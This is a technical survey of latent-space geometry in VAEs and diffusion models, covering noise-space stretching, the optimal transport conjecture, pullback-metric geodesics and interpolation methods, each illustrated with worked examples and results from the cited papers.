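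Li, Peng and Lin (2021), in *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, measured the discontinuities in five kinds of text VAE, which they trained on four datasets with 32 latent dimensions. They searched small cubes of latent space around encoded sentences in steps of one hundredth of the smallest encoder width. At each step they computed the stretch, measuring the change in output as a distance between distributions. They marked a point as a hole when its stretch was an outlier among the values found.

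The search found holes throughout the latent spaces. In one cube with sides of about 0.1, in a latent space more than 5 wide, it found over 200 holes along only 85 straight paths. Sentences on either side of a hole could be unrelated, such as "a crowd smiles at people" and "an old man plays with his dogs". Among models trained on the same dataset, those with denser holes tended to produce worse text, with correlations of at least 0.7 in absolute value.

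A hole in this sense still usually yields a passable sentence, but on a different subject. Li, Peng and Lin scored the decoded sentences by perplexity, which is higher when a separate language model assigns a text a lower probability. For the standard VAE on restaurant reviews, the average was 428 at holes, 386 at ordinary points beside them, and 18,241 at the same positions in an untrained model. The difference between holes and ordinary points was small, though statistically significant in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

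Two features of the method inflate the count. An outlier rule finds the steepest steps in any space, even one that is smooth for practical purposes, and a decoder that outputs words has to jump from one sentence to another somewhere. The result still counts against the idea that encoder noise guarantees similarity, because the steps were far smaller than any cloud. The VAE loss controls only the average over a cloud, so a cloud can contain a few bad points. The search also ran in the eight directions in which the codes vary most, and mapping such points back to 32 dimensions can put them outside every cloud, where the loss sets no requirement.

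Diffusion models avoid unreached regions. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that their noising process is constructed to turn the data distribution into the prior. This does not determine how far apart two neighbouring noise vectors end up when the sampler turns them into images.

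## How a diffusion sampler stretches and compresses noise space

An ideal deterministic sampler is continuous, so noise vectors that are close enough always give similar images. How close they need to be depends on how the data are spread out. In the simple example below, the distance in noise space between one kind of output and another is 0.4 for one dataset and less than a millionth for another.

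### Why two paths never meet

As DDIM's steps get smaller, it approaches the probability flow ODE, a differential equation that assigns a velocity to every point at every moment. To generate an image, the sampler starts at a noise vector and follows the velocities until no noise is left.

As long as the velocity varies smoothly from point to point, two different paths can never be at the same point at the same time. If they were, they would have the same velocity there and would coincide both forwards and backwards in time, so they would have started from the same noise. Different noise vectors therefore give different images, and each image leads back to exactly one noise vector. The map is continuous in both directions. Real samplers only approximate this. For example, a 50-step DDIM run is continuous but may not be exactly invertible.

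Continuity guarantees that noise vectors close enough to a given one produce similar outputs, but the distance that counts as close enough may be small. If the velocities of neighbouring points never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between the points, the gap between two paths can grow by a factor of at most $e^{L}$ per unit of time. With $L=1$, this bound allows the gap to grow by a factor of about 22,000 over ten units of time. *A Quantitative Approximation Framework for Flow Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a bound on how much the flow can amplify small differences, and notes that the amplification can be large when the data form strongly separated clusters and little noise remains.

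*Regularity of the score function in generative models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of data densities in any number of dimensions, one finite Lipschitz constant holds across the whole noise space. But a finite constant can still be enormous, even for data on a line.

### Two clusters on a line

Let the data be single numbers that form two equal Gaussian clusters, centred at −1 and +1, each with standard deviation $\sigma$. The clusters could represent cats and dogs. The noise is a single draw $z$ from a standard normal distribution.

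In one dimension, the sampler's paths can't cross, so a larger noise value $z$ always gives a larger output $x$. Only one increasing map turns the normal distribution into the data distribution, and it sends each percentile of the noise to the same percentile of the data. *Unified Continuous Generative Models* (2025) proves that the one-dimensional sampler is this map, under a growth condition on the data density. In its plots, two noising schedules take the same noise to the same output along different paths.

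The slope of the map is the stretch. A short interval of noise and the interval of outputs that it produces must contain the same probability, so

$$\frac{dx}{dz}=\frac{\varphi(z)}{p(x)}$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $p$ is the density of the data. The sampler stretches noise space where data are rare and compresses it where they are common. At the midpoint, where $z=0$ and $x=0$, the slope is

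$$\sigma\,e^{1/(2\sigma^2)}$$

| Cluster width σ | Slope at the midpoint | Noise step that moves the output from −0.5 to +0.5 | Output change as $z$ goes from 0.5 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 745 | 0.057 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 0.0000007 | 0.08 |

For σ = 0.25, a step of 0.057 across the midpoint changes the output from a cat to a dog. A step almost nine times as long, from 0.5 to 1.0, moves the output only from 0.93 to 1.12, well inside the dog cluster. The slope is 745 only at the midpoint and averages about 17.5 over the 0.057 step.

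Tests on randomly drawn noise can easily miss this stretching, because only 2.3% of draws land in the 0.057-wide window around the midpoint. Everywhere else the sampler stretches distances only mildly, if at all, and for most of the noise it brings points closer together. Narrower clusters make both the stretching and the compression stronger, because the sampler squeezes each half of the noise into a smaller range of outputs and leaves a thinner window of noise for the outputs between clusters.

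### When the stretching happens

Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, analysed the same two clusters. Their Proposition 4.1 gives the rate at which neighbouring paths separate at the midpoint:

$$\lambda=\frac{\beta}{2}\left(1+\frac{1-\sigma^2}{\sigma^4}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the speed at which the noising process mixes in noise. A rate of $\lambda$ means the gap between two paths grows by $\lambda$ times its current size per unit of time. The rate is $6.5\beta$ for σ = 0.5 and $120.5\beta$ for σ = 0.25, and it grows without limit as the clusters shrink to points.

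This is the rate at the last moment of sampling, not the total stretch. The proof also gives the rate at every earlier moment. Integrating the rates over the whole run gives $1/(2\sigma^2)+\log\sigma$, and the exponential of this integral is exactly the slope at the midpoint, $\sigma e^{1/(2\sigma^2)}$.

Most of the separation comes very late. In DDIM's notation, $\alpha_t$ rises towards 1 as the image emerges. With σ = 0.25, the gap between two paths that start extremely close together on either side of the midpoint has grown only 2.5-fold when $\alpha_t$ reaches 0.8 and about 13.5-fold at 0.93, but it reaches 745 times its original size by the end. Paths that start further from the midpoint drift towards one cluster earlier and separate less.

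Something similar seems to happen with photographs. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models*, tracked 50,000 sampling paths of a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. On average, the paths bent away from a straight line as the noise level fell from 80 to about 10, and then returned to it. They suggest that all the clusters in the data influence a noise vector at first, and that a single cluster attracts it strongly after the turning point.

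They also describe the paths as almost straight, with a largest deviation of about 16 over a distance of 4,428. This doesn't show that neighbouring noise vectors stay together, because most of that distance is noise being removed. A noise vector with 3,072 numbers and a standard deviation of 80 has a length of about 4,434. A deviation of 16 is large on the scale of images, since the model's first estimate of the finished picture, which is close to the average of the dataset, is only about 26 from its last estimate.

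Lobashev and colleagues argue that real images are an extreme case of the two clusters, because natural images lie on separate, thin surfaces in pixel space. They say a sampler that maps one connected cloud of noise onto these surfaces must have a diverging Lipschitz constant at the boundaries between regions of noise that map to different surfaces. Their experiments with Stable Diffusion found abrupt changes at such boundaries. A trained network with finite weights can't have an infinite slope, so "diverging" here means too steep for any practical step size.

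### What changes in many dimensions

In many dimensions, the rule about equal probability applies to volumes. The sampler has to enlarge volume where images are rarer than the noise that produces them. It can stretch one direction a thousandfold while compressing others, or stretch many directions slightly. The density of the data therefore no longer determines how much the sampler stretches any particular direction.

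The narrow window between clusters carries over to higher dimensions. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far apart two large regions of noise can be. Suppose 2.3% of a model's images are ambiguous and the rest fall into two equal groups. Then there are two noise vectors at most about 0.057 apart whose images belong to different groups. This bound equals the distance in the one-dimensional case, and it holds in any number of dimensions for any sampler that starts from Gaussian noise.

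The same theorem also limits how many noise vectors can be far from a boundary between two kinds of image. If half of them give indoor scenes and half outdoor scenes, at least 95% lie within 2 units of a vector that gives the other kind. That is about 1% of the distance between two random noise vectors in Stable Diffusion v1, which are typically about 181 units apart.

A random step rarely leads to such a neighbour. In the most favourable case, the boundary is flat and the sign of one coordinate decides whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. Adding random noise with standard deviation 0.1 moves the vector 12.8 units, but about 0.1 units along that coordinate, so the scene changes for only 3.2% of vectors. A step of 2 units straight towards the boundary would change the scene for about 95%. Random steps would cross a more complicated boundary more often, because more vectors lie close to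 it.

The ordering does not carry over to higher dimensions, because points in a plane have no natural order. Many continuous, invertible maps turn Gaussian noise into the same distribution of images, since rotating the noise first leaves its distribution unchanged, as with a VAE's latent space. In a diffusion model, the noising process determines which noise maps to which image. The most influential proposal about this pairing is that the sampler changes pixel values as little as possible.

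### Does the sampler move pixels as little as possible?

The optimal transport map from one distribution to another is the map between them that moves points the smallest average squared distance. On a line, it is the increasing map from the example above. Khrulkov, Ryzhakov and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport*, proposed that a diffusion model's map between images and noise is also optimal, or close enough that the difference doesn't matter.

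Their argument starts from the known fact that, at each moment, the flow carries the current distribution to the next one while moving points as little as possible on average. Combining such steps need not minimize the overall movement, but they conjectured that it does when the final distribution is a standard normal.

If the sampler's map from noise to images is an optimal transport map, an image's noise is tied to its pixels. The angle between the difference of two images and the difference of their noise vectors is then never more than 90 degrees. Similar noise would go with similar colour, texture and layout, and with similar meaning only as far as meaning depends on those.

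Khrulkov and colleagues proved the claim for data with a multivariate Gaussian distribution. In that case, the map from image to noise subtracts the mean image and divides each principal direction of the data by its standard deviation. The map from noise to image stretches each direction by that same standard deviation. In photographs, the directions with the largest standard deviations are coarse patterns such as overall brightness. A short step in noise space along one of them can change the picture more than a much longer step spread across thousands of fine details.

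For other data they relied on experiments:

- They generated 100 random densities in each of 2, 3 and 7 dimensions, computed the flow numerically, and compared its transport cost with the lowest cost of pairing the same sampled points. The largest relative difference was about $6\times10^{-15}$, which is rounding error.
- They inverted 500 validation images each of cats, dogs and wild animals. The costs again matched to rounding error.
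- They gave the same noise to models trained separately on cats, dogs and wild animals. In most cases the pictures shared pose and texture. One ImageNet model, given the same noise and different class labels, produced roosters and pizzas with matching textures. BigGAN, a class-conditional GAN, showed nothing similar.

The numerical matches are weaker evidence than they look, because the sampler's pairing exceeds the minimum transport cost only if swapping partners among the sampled points would lower the total. With a few hundred points in 196,608 dimensions, a somewhat suboptimal map can still pair every point as the optimal map would. Khrulkov and colleagues acknowledge that an exact match is unsurprising in this setting. The shared poses and textures are better evidence for a link between noise and pixels, but other maps close to the optimal one could produce them too.

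The conjecture is false in general. Lavenant and Santambrogio (2022), in *The Flow Map of the Fokker-Planck Equation Does Not Provide Optimal Transport*, showed that if the map were optimal for a distribution and all its partly noised versions, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density would have to commute with the matrix of first derivatives of the map at every point. They then constructed a slightly distorted two-dimensional Gaussian for which the matrices do not commute, so the conjecture fails for at least one of its noised versions. The conjecture does hold for data that is Gaussian, radially symmetric, or has independent coordinates.

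Khrulkov and colleagues responded that the proof shows a difference at only one point, and that when they tested the counterexample, the two maps again matched to within rounding error. But both maps are smooth, so if they differ at one point, they also differ around it. The match suggests that the test is too coarse to detect small differences from the optimal map. Lavenant and Santambrogio accept that the map appears to be almost optimal in practice, but leave open how far from optimal it is.

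Later work supports the counterexample. In *Efficiently Access Diffusion Fisher*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the map numerically under four common noise schedules, using the second derivatives of the log-density. They found it optimal only when the data were Gaussian or had an affine form. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes the map as generally not optimal. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes a related failure in flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that many newer generators use. Even between two Gaussians, the flow can include a rotation that an optimal map would not have.

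The more important limitation for nearness is that an optimal transport map can stretch distances by any amount. The sampler in the two-cluster example is exactly optimal, yet its slope at the midpoint is 745. Near-optimality can explain why the same noise vector gives a dark picture with a shape on the left in several models, but it does not guarantee that a slightly different vector will produce the same animal.

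### Many noises, one meaning

The sampler maps each noise vector to a different image, but many of those images have the same meaning. *Determinism of Randomness* (Yan, Zhai et al., 2025) uses this to explain why the random seed alone can determine whether an image follows its prompt.

Yan and colleagues add a second map that turns the sampler's output image into a short vector of CLIP or DINO features, which represent the image's meaning. For a small step $\delta$ in noise space, the change in meaning is approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives) of the combined map from noise to features. If $J\delta=0$, the step changes the image but, to first order, not its meaning. They assume that only a few directions in noise space affect meaning.

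The two-cluster example shows this if we add a second coordinate, so that the first decides between cat and dog and the second sets the shade of the background. Moving the noise 0.057 along the first coordinate can change the animal, but moving it any distance along the second never does. All the noise vectors that give the same animal form a large connected region, and we can't infer from the distance between two of them how much their images differ in content.

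Part of this conclusion follows from how meaning is measured. The noise vector for a 1024×1024 FLUX.1 image has 262,144 numbers, and a typical CLIP model describes an image with 768. So to first order, at least 261,376 independent directions in noise space leave the CLIP features unchanged, whatever the sampler does. These directions differ from point to point, so a long straight step along one of them can still change the meaning.

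Yan and colleagues found that sensitivity to noise depends on direction. Keeping the noise vector's length fixed, they moved it a small distance in 32 random directions and in the prompt direction, which is the difference between the denoiser's predictions with and without the prompt. In six models for images, video and 3D objects, the step along the prompt direction changed the features about 2.0 to 2.6 times as much as the average random step, and more than any single random step.

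The contrast is smaller than the theory might suggest. If only 768 of the 262,144 directions mattered, all equally, a step along one of them would change the features about 18 times as much as a random step of the same length. The contrast may be smaller because the prompt direction includes much that doesn't affect meaning, or because the steps were long enough for the response to level off. Yan and colleagues also report that over 96% of the prompt direction lies within the 16 most sensitive directions they found, but a high figure was likely because they built those 16 from a set that included the prompt direction itself.

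Another of their tests compared six random directions at a time on the image generator Z-Image, across 211 prompts and six measures of meaning. The most sensitive combination of directions changed the features only about four times as much as the least sensitive. This rules out a single dominant direction, but six directions are too few to show how many of the hundreds of thousands matter.

The practical test was to move each noise vector a short way along the prompt direction before generating. The best step was about 6 units, roughly 1% of a FLUX.1 noise vector's length of 512. Over 48 prompts with eight seeds each, the average HPSv3 score, which predicts human preference, rose from 10.47 to 10.67. In side-by-side examples, the matching direction produced the requested layout or readable text more often than a random direction or the direction for an unrelated prompt, neither of which did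 so reliably.

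## Measuring latent distance through the decoder

Decoders and samplers stretch some parts of a latent space far more than others, so the straight-line distance between two latent points is a poor guide to how different their outputs are. Researchers can correct for this without retraining the model if they measure distance by how much the output changes along a path between the points.

### The pullback metric

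Close to a latent point $z$, a smooth decoder $g$ behaves almost like a linear map. Its Jacobian $J(z)$ is the matrix of its partial derivatives, with one row for each output number and one column for each latent coordinate. A small step $\delta$ changes the output by about $J(z)\delta$, and the squared length of this change is

$$\|J(z)\,\delta\|^2=\delta^\top G(z)\,\delta,\qquad G(z)=J(z)^\top J(z)$$

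Geometers call $G(z)$ the pullback metric because it carries the output's distances back to the latent space. The decoder stretches a small latent step $\delta$ by a factor of $\sqrt{\delta^\top G(z)\,\delta}\,/\,\lVert\delta\rVert$.

Nazari, Damrich and Hamprecht (2023), in *Geometric Autoencoders*, illustrate this with the map $g(x,y)=(x^2,y^2)$, which takes two latent numbers to two output numbers. Its Jacobian is diagonal, with entries $2x$ and $2y$, so $G$ is also diagonal, with entries $4x^2$ and $4y^2$. The stretch along $x$ is therefore 2 at $x=1$, 4 at $x=2$ and 6 at $x=3$. The table compares three points with $(2,2)$, whose output is $(4,4)$.

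| Latent point | Euclidean distance from (2, 2) | Output | Distance between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 4) | 3 |
| (3, 2) | 1 | (9, 4) | 5 |
| (2.7, 2) | 0.7 | (7.29, 4) | 3.29 |

Steps of equal length to the left and right change the output by 3 and 5, respectively. Of the three neighbours, $(2.7,2)$ is the nearest in latent space, but $(1,2)$ has the most similar output.

Trained networks have the same problem. Nazari and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder to compress points on a globe into two numbers, which gives a flat map of the Earth. North and South America each look bigger on this map than Eurasia and Africa combined. The reconstructions were still accurate, because the decoder shrinks the Americas again and enlarges everything else. Accurate reconstruction is therefore not evidence that latent distances are in proportion.

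### From small steps to geodesics

Between points that are further apart, the stretch changes along the way, so one has to add up many small steps. If $\gamma(t)$ is a path through latent space, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, its length under the pullback metric is

$$\int_0^1\sqrt{\dot\gamma(t)^\top G(\gamma(t))\,\dot\gamma(t)}\;dt$$

which is also the ordinary length of the decoded curve. The shortest path is called a geodesic, and its length is the geodesic distance.

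In the example above, the latent points $(1,3)$ and $(3,1)$ decode to $(1,9)$ and $(9,1)$. The straight line between the latent points decodes to a curve of length 11.77. The shortest path between the outputs is a straight line of length 11.31, which corresponds in latent space to an arc of the circle $x^2+y^2=10$. This arc is the geodesic. It is longer than the straight latent line in Euclidean distance (2.93 against 2.83) but shorter after decoding.

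The outputs of this toy decoder fill a flat region, so the geodesic distance equals the straight-line distance between outputs. The outputs of a real decoder with few latent numbers form a curved surface, and a geodesic has to stay on that surface. For example, the ends of a half-circle of radius 1 are 2 apart in a straight line but 3.14 apart along the curve. Between two photographs of faces, the straight line is a cross-fade with both faces half-transparent in the middle, while a geodesic passes only through pictures the decoder can produce.

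In practice, researchers find geodesics by optimisation. In *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017) place a row of points on a straight line between two latent points, decode them all, and move the inner points to reduce the sum of squared differences between successive outputs. This avoids the second derivatives that the geodesic equation requires.

### Clustering handwritten digits

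Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, tested whether such distances match meaning better than Euclidean ones. They trained a VAE on each of three sets of three handwritten digits from MNIST, with 1,000 images per digit. After dividing each set into ten subsets, they ran k-means, which groups points around a chosen number of centres, once with each distance. They scored the clusters by F-measure, which is 100% when the clusters match the digit labels exactly.

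| Digits | Euclidean distance | Geodesic distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 77.6% | 94.3% |
| 3, 4, 7 | 77.8% | 89.5% |
| 5, 6, 9 | 64.9% | 81.1% |

The gains of 12 to 17 points far exceed the variation between subsets, which was 1 to 2.5 points. But all ten subsets came from the same trained VAE, so that variation does not include the effect of retraining.

Euclidean distance did badly because the VAE's prior packs the codes of all three digits into one roughly Gaussian cloud, where a 0 and a 1 on opposite sides of a class boundary can be closer together than two 0s. K-means with Euclidean distance finds little structure in such a cloud.

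The geodesic distance had extra help from the decoder's uncertainty. A VAE decoder can output a mean $\mu(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(z)$ for every pixel. Arvanitidis and colleagues proved that the expected pullback metric is then the sum of two terms:

$$\bar G(z)=J_\mu(z)^\top J_\mu(z)+J_\sigma(z)^\top J_\sigma(z)$$

The second term makes a path longer wherever the decoder's uncertainty changes. Suppose that σ rises by 0.5 at each of an image's 784 pixels as a path enters a region without data, and falls by 0.5 as the path leaves. The path is then at least $2\times0.5\times\sqrt{784}=28$ units long, even if the mean image stays the same. Two images of this size with pixel values from 0 to 1 can be at most 28 units apart, so the shortest path will usually go around the region.

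An ordinary network doesn't produce this effect, because it learns σ only where there are training data, and its values elsewhere are arbitrary. Arvanitidis and colleagues replaced it with a network whose σ grows with distance from the encoded data. The improvement in clustering may therefore come partly from accounting for where the data lie, and not only from measuring how the picture changes, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. Avoiding gaps helps when gaps separate the classes, as they roughly do for digits. *A Likely Geometry of Generative Models* (2025) notes that geodesics can still leave the regions where data are likely unless the metric takes uncertainty into account.

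### When the correction changes little

Shao and colleagues measured geodesics without an uncertainty term and found a much smaller effect on photographs. As a check, they first trained a VAE on points from a saddle-shaped surface, where the geodesic between two distant points was about 35% shorter than the decoded straight line. They then trained VAEs with 32 latent dimensions on celebrity faces (CelebA) and street photographs of house numbers (SVHN). Geodesics were still shorter than straight lines, but by much less, and the two kinds of path gave similar pictures.

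They also tested whether images with the same label lie closer together. Their score is 1 minus the share of the total squared distance that comes from pairs of images with the same label, so higher is better. Even meaningless labels get a high score, because most pairs have different labels. The last column below gives the score expected if labels were unrelated to distance, calculated from the group sizes.

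| Images | Geodesic | Euclidean | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: 4 groups of 100 faces, by hair colour and open or closed mouth | 0.778 | 0.764 | 0.752 |
| SVHN: 10 groups of 50 images, by digit | 0.9025 | 0.9021 | 0.9018 |

On CelebA, the average squared distance within a group was 89% of the average over all pairs when measured along geodesics and 95% when measured with Euclidean distance, so geodesics separated the groups slightly better. On SVHN, both figures were above 99%, so images of the same digit were hardly closer on average than images of different digits.

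Several differences could explain the better result on MNIST. Arvanitidis and colleagues included uncertainty. MNIST digits are also white on black, so pixel distance depends mostly on the shape of the digit, while house numbers differ in colour and lighting, which change many more pixels than the digit does.

The correction matters more where the decoder stretches the latent space unevenly, which depends on the data. Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, estimated how much a decoder expands the space around each encoded image. The expansion was nearly uniform for CelebA faces, consistent with Shao and colleagues' finding, but varied widely for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet encoded with a tokenizer from Stable Diffusion v1. Computing all the stretches at a point was infeasible, so Rao and colleagues used the 20 largest, out of 4,096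 for a 256×256 image.

In both of the uneven datasets, images with more fine detail had higher expansion (correlations of 0.72 and 0.64). A step of a given size in the tokenizer's code therefore tends to change the pixels more in a picture of foliage than in one of clear sky. The meaning may not change more, though, since foliage with different leaves is still foliage.

The case for this correction is clearer for molecules. *PepCompass* (Możejko, Bielecki and colleagues, 2026) studied a generative model of peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. It took 300 pairs of peptides known to kill bacteria, each pair differing by at least ten edits, and compared straight latent lines with paths optimised to be short after decoding. The average decoded length fell from 1,602 to 1,240, or 23%. Some reduction was certain because the optimisation targets length, but the optimised paths also passed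 through more peptides with high predicted activity, which it did not target. They averaged 18.9 such peptides, against 11.7 for straight lines, although both numbers varied a lot between pairs.

The benefit for small steps was less consistent. Możejko and colleagues also searched for better peptides by random walks from six starting points, comparing Euclidean walks with walks that adapt to the decoder. On their own, the adaptive walks found better peptides than the Euclidean walks from three starting points, did worse from two and tied on one. When the search also tried the individual mutations to which the decoder was most sensitive, the adaptive version did better from all six.

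Their decoders also violated the pullback metric's assumption that the Jacobian has full rank. In two peptide models, the rank was lower than the number of latent dimensions, so some latent directions had no effect on the output. The metric assigns zero length to movement in those directions, as it does along a collapsed coordinate of a VAE. Możejko and colleagues handled this by restricting $G$ at each point to the directions that change the decoder's output.

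### Do the distances survive retraining?

Euclidean distances in a VAE's latent space can change from one training run to the next because the latent coordinates are not identifiable. Syrota and colleagues tested whether geodesic distances are more stable in practice, as their proof implies. They trained 30 models from different random seeds and measured the distances between the same 100 random pairs of test images in every model. For each pair, they computed the coefficient of variation of the distance across the 30 models (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which is low when the runs agree.

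They ran the test in two settings. The first used three MNIST digits, a two-dimensional latent space and a decoder that never maps two latent points to the same output, as the proof requires. The second used CelebA and an ordinary convolutional VAE with 64 latent dimensions, whose decoder is not guaranteed to meet that requirement.

To account for uncertainty, Syrota and colleagues trained an ensemble of 8 decoders. They measured each step along a path by comparing one randomly chosen decoder's output at the current point with another's output at the next point. Steps are longer where the decoders disagree, so geodesics avoid those regions, much as they do with the σ term.

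In both settings, the coefficients of variation were lower on average and less spread out for geodesic distances than for Euclidean distances. The significance tests give t-statistics of −8.64 for MNIST and −22.33 for CelebA, both with a p-value of 1.00. Syrota and colleagues use the claim they want to support, that geodesic distances vary less, as the null hypothesis rather than the alternative. The p-values therefore mean only that the data do not contradict this claim.

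The t-statistics are large and negative because geodesic distances varied much less. A test of the null hypothesis that geodesic distances vary at least as much would give p-values close to zero. The exact significance is uncertain because all 100 pairs come from the same 30 models and so are not independent, but the direction of the result is clear.

On CelebA, the geodesic and straight-line interpolations looked almost the same even though their distances behaved differently. With a single latent number, for example, there is only one route between two points, so the geodesic and the straight line are identical. The decoder can still stretch some parts of that route much more than others, as in the two-cluster example, where the slope at the midpoint was 745. Shao and colleagues' finding that geodesics are nearly straight therefore doesn't show that Euclidean distances are accurate. Measuring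 distance through the decoder may be unnecessary for smooth interpolation but still matter for judging which of two images is closer to a third.

A stable distance isn't necessarily meaningful either. Syrota and colleagues point out that a distance that always equals 1 between two different points would be perfectly identifiable but almost uninformative. The pixel distance between two original photographs doesn't change when someone retrains a model, but it is a poor measure of meaning.

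### The choice of yardstick

The main objection to the pullback metric is that it depends on the distance chosen for outputs. With $G=J^\top J$, this is the distance between pixel values, so two latent points are close if some path between them changes the decoded pixels little in total. Moving a dog slightly to the left may therefore count as a larger change than turning its eyes into a cat's.

Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of output distance directly affects the result, but argue that most data come with units of measurement and that the metric uses the output distance only over tiny steps. This works well for measurements such as gene activity, but the units of photographs are brightness values, which people don't use to judge content.

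The objection is especially strong for a diffusion model's noise space. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes separate geometries for deterministic and stochastic samplers. An ideal deterministic sampler on pixels is invertible, and its output has as many dimensions as its noise input. If its outputs fill the whole pixel space, the geodesic between two noise vectors decodes to a straight line between the two images, which is a cross-fade. The geodesic distance then equals the pixel distance, so measuring it in noise space adds nothing.

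A different yardstick changes this. If $A$ is the Jacobian of a vision network that turns an image into features, and $Q$ is a matrix of weights for those features, the metric becomes

$$G(z)=J(z)^\top A^\top Q\,A\,J(z)$$

*JLD* (2026) describes many perceptual distances, including LPIPS, in this form and notes that they differ mainly in the choice of $Q$. Some researchers use a diffusion model's own bottleneck features instead.

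Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, compared four ways of interpolating between images in the same generator, StyleGAN2:

- Straight latent lines gave warped pictures and animals of ambiguous species.
- Geodesics based on pixel distance blended features of the two endpoints.
- Geodesics based on the features of a standard ResNet-50 image classifier kept the content more consistent, but pictures still faded or changed abruptly.
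- Geodesics based on a robust ResNet-50 changed smoothly and coherently. A robust classifier is one trained to resist tiny image changes designed to fool it.

This comparison relies on example images, and its results may not carry over to VAEs or diffusion models because StyleGAN2 is a GAN. Another experiment in the same paper shows that the same images can be near or far depending on the distance measure. It compared counterfactuals, which are images altered until a classifier changes its answer, from the paper's new method and from REVISE, an older method that penalises pixel distance. On animal faces, REVISE stayed closer to the original by pixel distance (0.73 against 1.14), while the new method stayed much closer by robust features (0.31 against 2.70). The new method's lead on robust features is unsurprising, since it optimises a distance of that kind.

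For text, the decoder outputs probabilities over words, so a natural choice is a distance between probability distributions. *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025) describes how to pull back such a distance to the latent space using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. A small distance doesn't guarantee semantic similarity here either, because changing "good" to "bad" can alter the word probabilities as much as changing "good" to "great". For a Gaussian image decoder with fixed variance, the KL divergence is proportional to the squared pixel distance between the mean images, so it has the same problem as pixel distance.

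### Cost

For one 512×512 image, the Jacobian of Stable Diffusion v1's tokenizer decoder has 786,432 rows and 16,384 columns, or about 12.9 billion entries. Storing it for a single latent point takes 52 gigabytes at standard precision. *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* (2026) reports that even methods that avoid building the full matrix were too computationally demanding for anything but toy networks, and approximates the matrix by slightly changing one latent coordinate at a time. For this tokenizer, that would take over 16,000 decodings per point, while estimating the stretch in one chosen direction takes only two.

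Geodesic distances take much more computation, because each pair of points needs its own optimisation, and every step decodes all the intermediate points again. Comparing all pairs among 1,000 images would take 499,500 optimisations. Chen, Ferroni and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Geodesics for Deep Generative Models*, reduced the computation by sampling points from the region that encoded data occupy, linking them into a graph, and searching the graph for the shortest path. They report no notable loss of quality on VAEs trained on images of chairs and clothing and on human movement data.

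For large tokenizers, one can measure local changes instead of computing geodesics. *What Matters for Diffusion-Friendly Latent Manifold?* (2026) decodes slightly perturbed latent codes and uses LPIPS to measure how much the images change. This method needs no Jacobian and replaces pixel distance with a perceptual one, but it gives no distance between two images that are far apart.

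## Interpolation studies

An interpolation study decodes a series of points between two latent points and judges the outputs as a sequence. If every output looks real and resembles the one before it, researchers usually conclude that the latent space is smooth. Many papers on generative models include such a sequence, partly because readers can judge it at a glance. The sequence is weaker evidence about nearby points than it looks, because the two endpoints are usually far apart, as are the points decoded between them, and a sequence can look gradual even if its content follows no order.

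Interpolation studies differ in how they obtain the two endpoints (by encoding an input, inverting a photograph or sampling at random), which path they take between them, and how they judge the outputs.

### Lines, arcs and lengths

Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the two points, and let $\lambda$ run from 0 to 1. Linear interpolation follows the straight line:

$$z_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,z_1+\lambda\,z_2$$

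Spherical interpolation follows an arc instead. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, borrowed the formula from computer animation, where it turns one rotation into another. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors,

$$z_\lambda=\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_1+\frac{\sin(\lambda\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_2$$

A norm-corrected method keeps the direction of the straight-line point and changes its length. Landolsi and Kahl (2025), in *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models*, describe a version that blends the lengths of the two ends:

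$$z_\lambda=\frac{(1-\lambda)\|z_1\|+\lambda\|z_2\|}{\|(1-\lambda)z_1+\lambda z_2\|}\,\big((1-\lambda)z_1+\lambda z_2\big)$$

Normalised interpolation, a simpler version, divides the straight-line point by $\sqrt{(1-\lambda)^2+\lambda^2}$.

The corrections exist because the straight line between two Gaussian noise vectors passes too close to the origin. At the midpoint, each coordinate is the average of two independent numbers with variance 1, so its variance is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and its standard deviation is 0.71. The whole vector therefore has about 0.71 of the usual length. This shortfall is more unusual in higher dimensions, because Chen and colleagues prove that the length of a noise vector grows with the square root of the dimension while the variation in that length stays about the same.

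| Numbers in the vector | Usual length | Length at the straight midpoint | Shortfall, in standard deviations of the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.89 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.1 | 4 |
| 16,384 (Stable Diffusion v1) | 128 | 90.5 | 53 |
| 262,144 (FLUX.1, 1024×1024) | 512 | 362 | 212 |

The row for 100 numbers is White's own example. Interpolating in a straight line causes no problems in a two-dimensional textbook VAE, but in the noise space of an image generator, the line's midpoint is a vector that practically never occurred in training.

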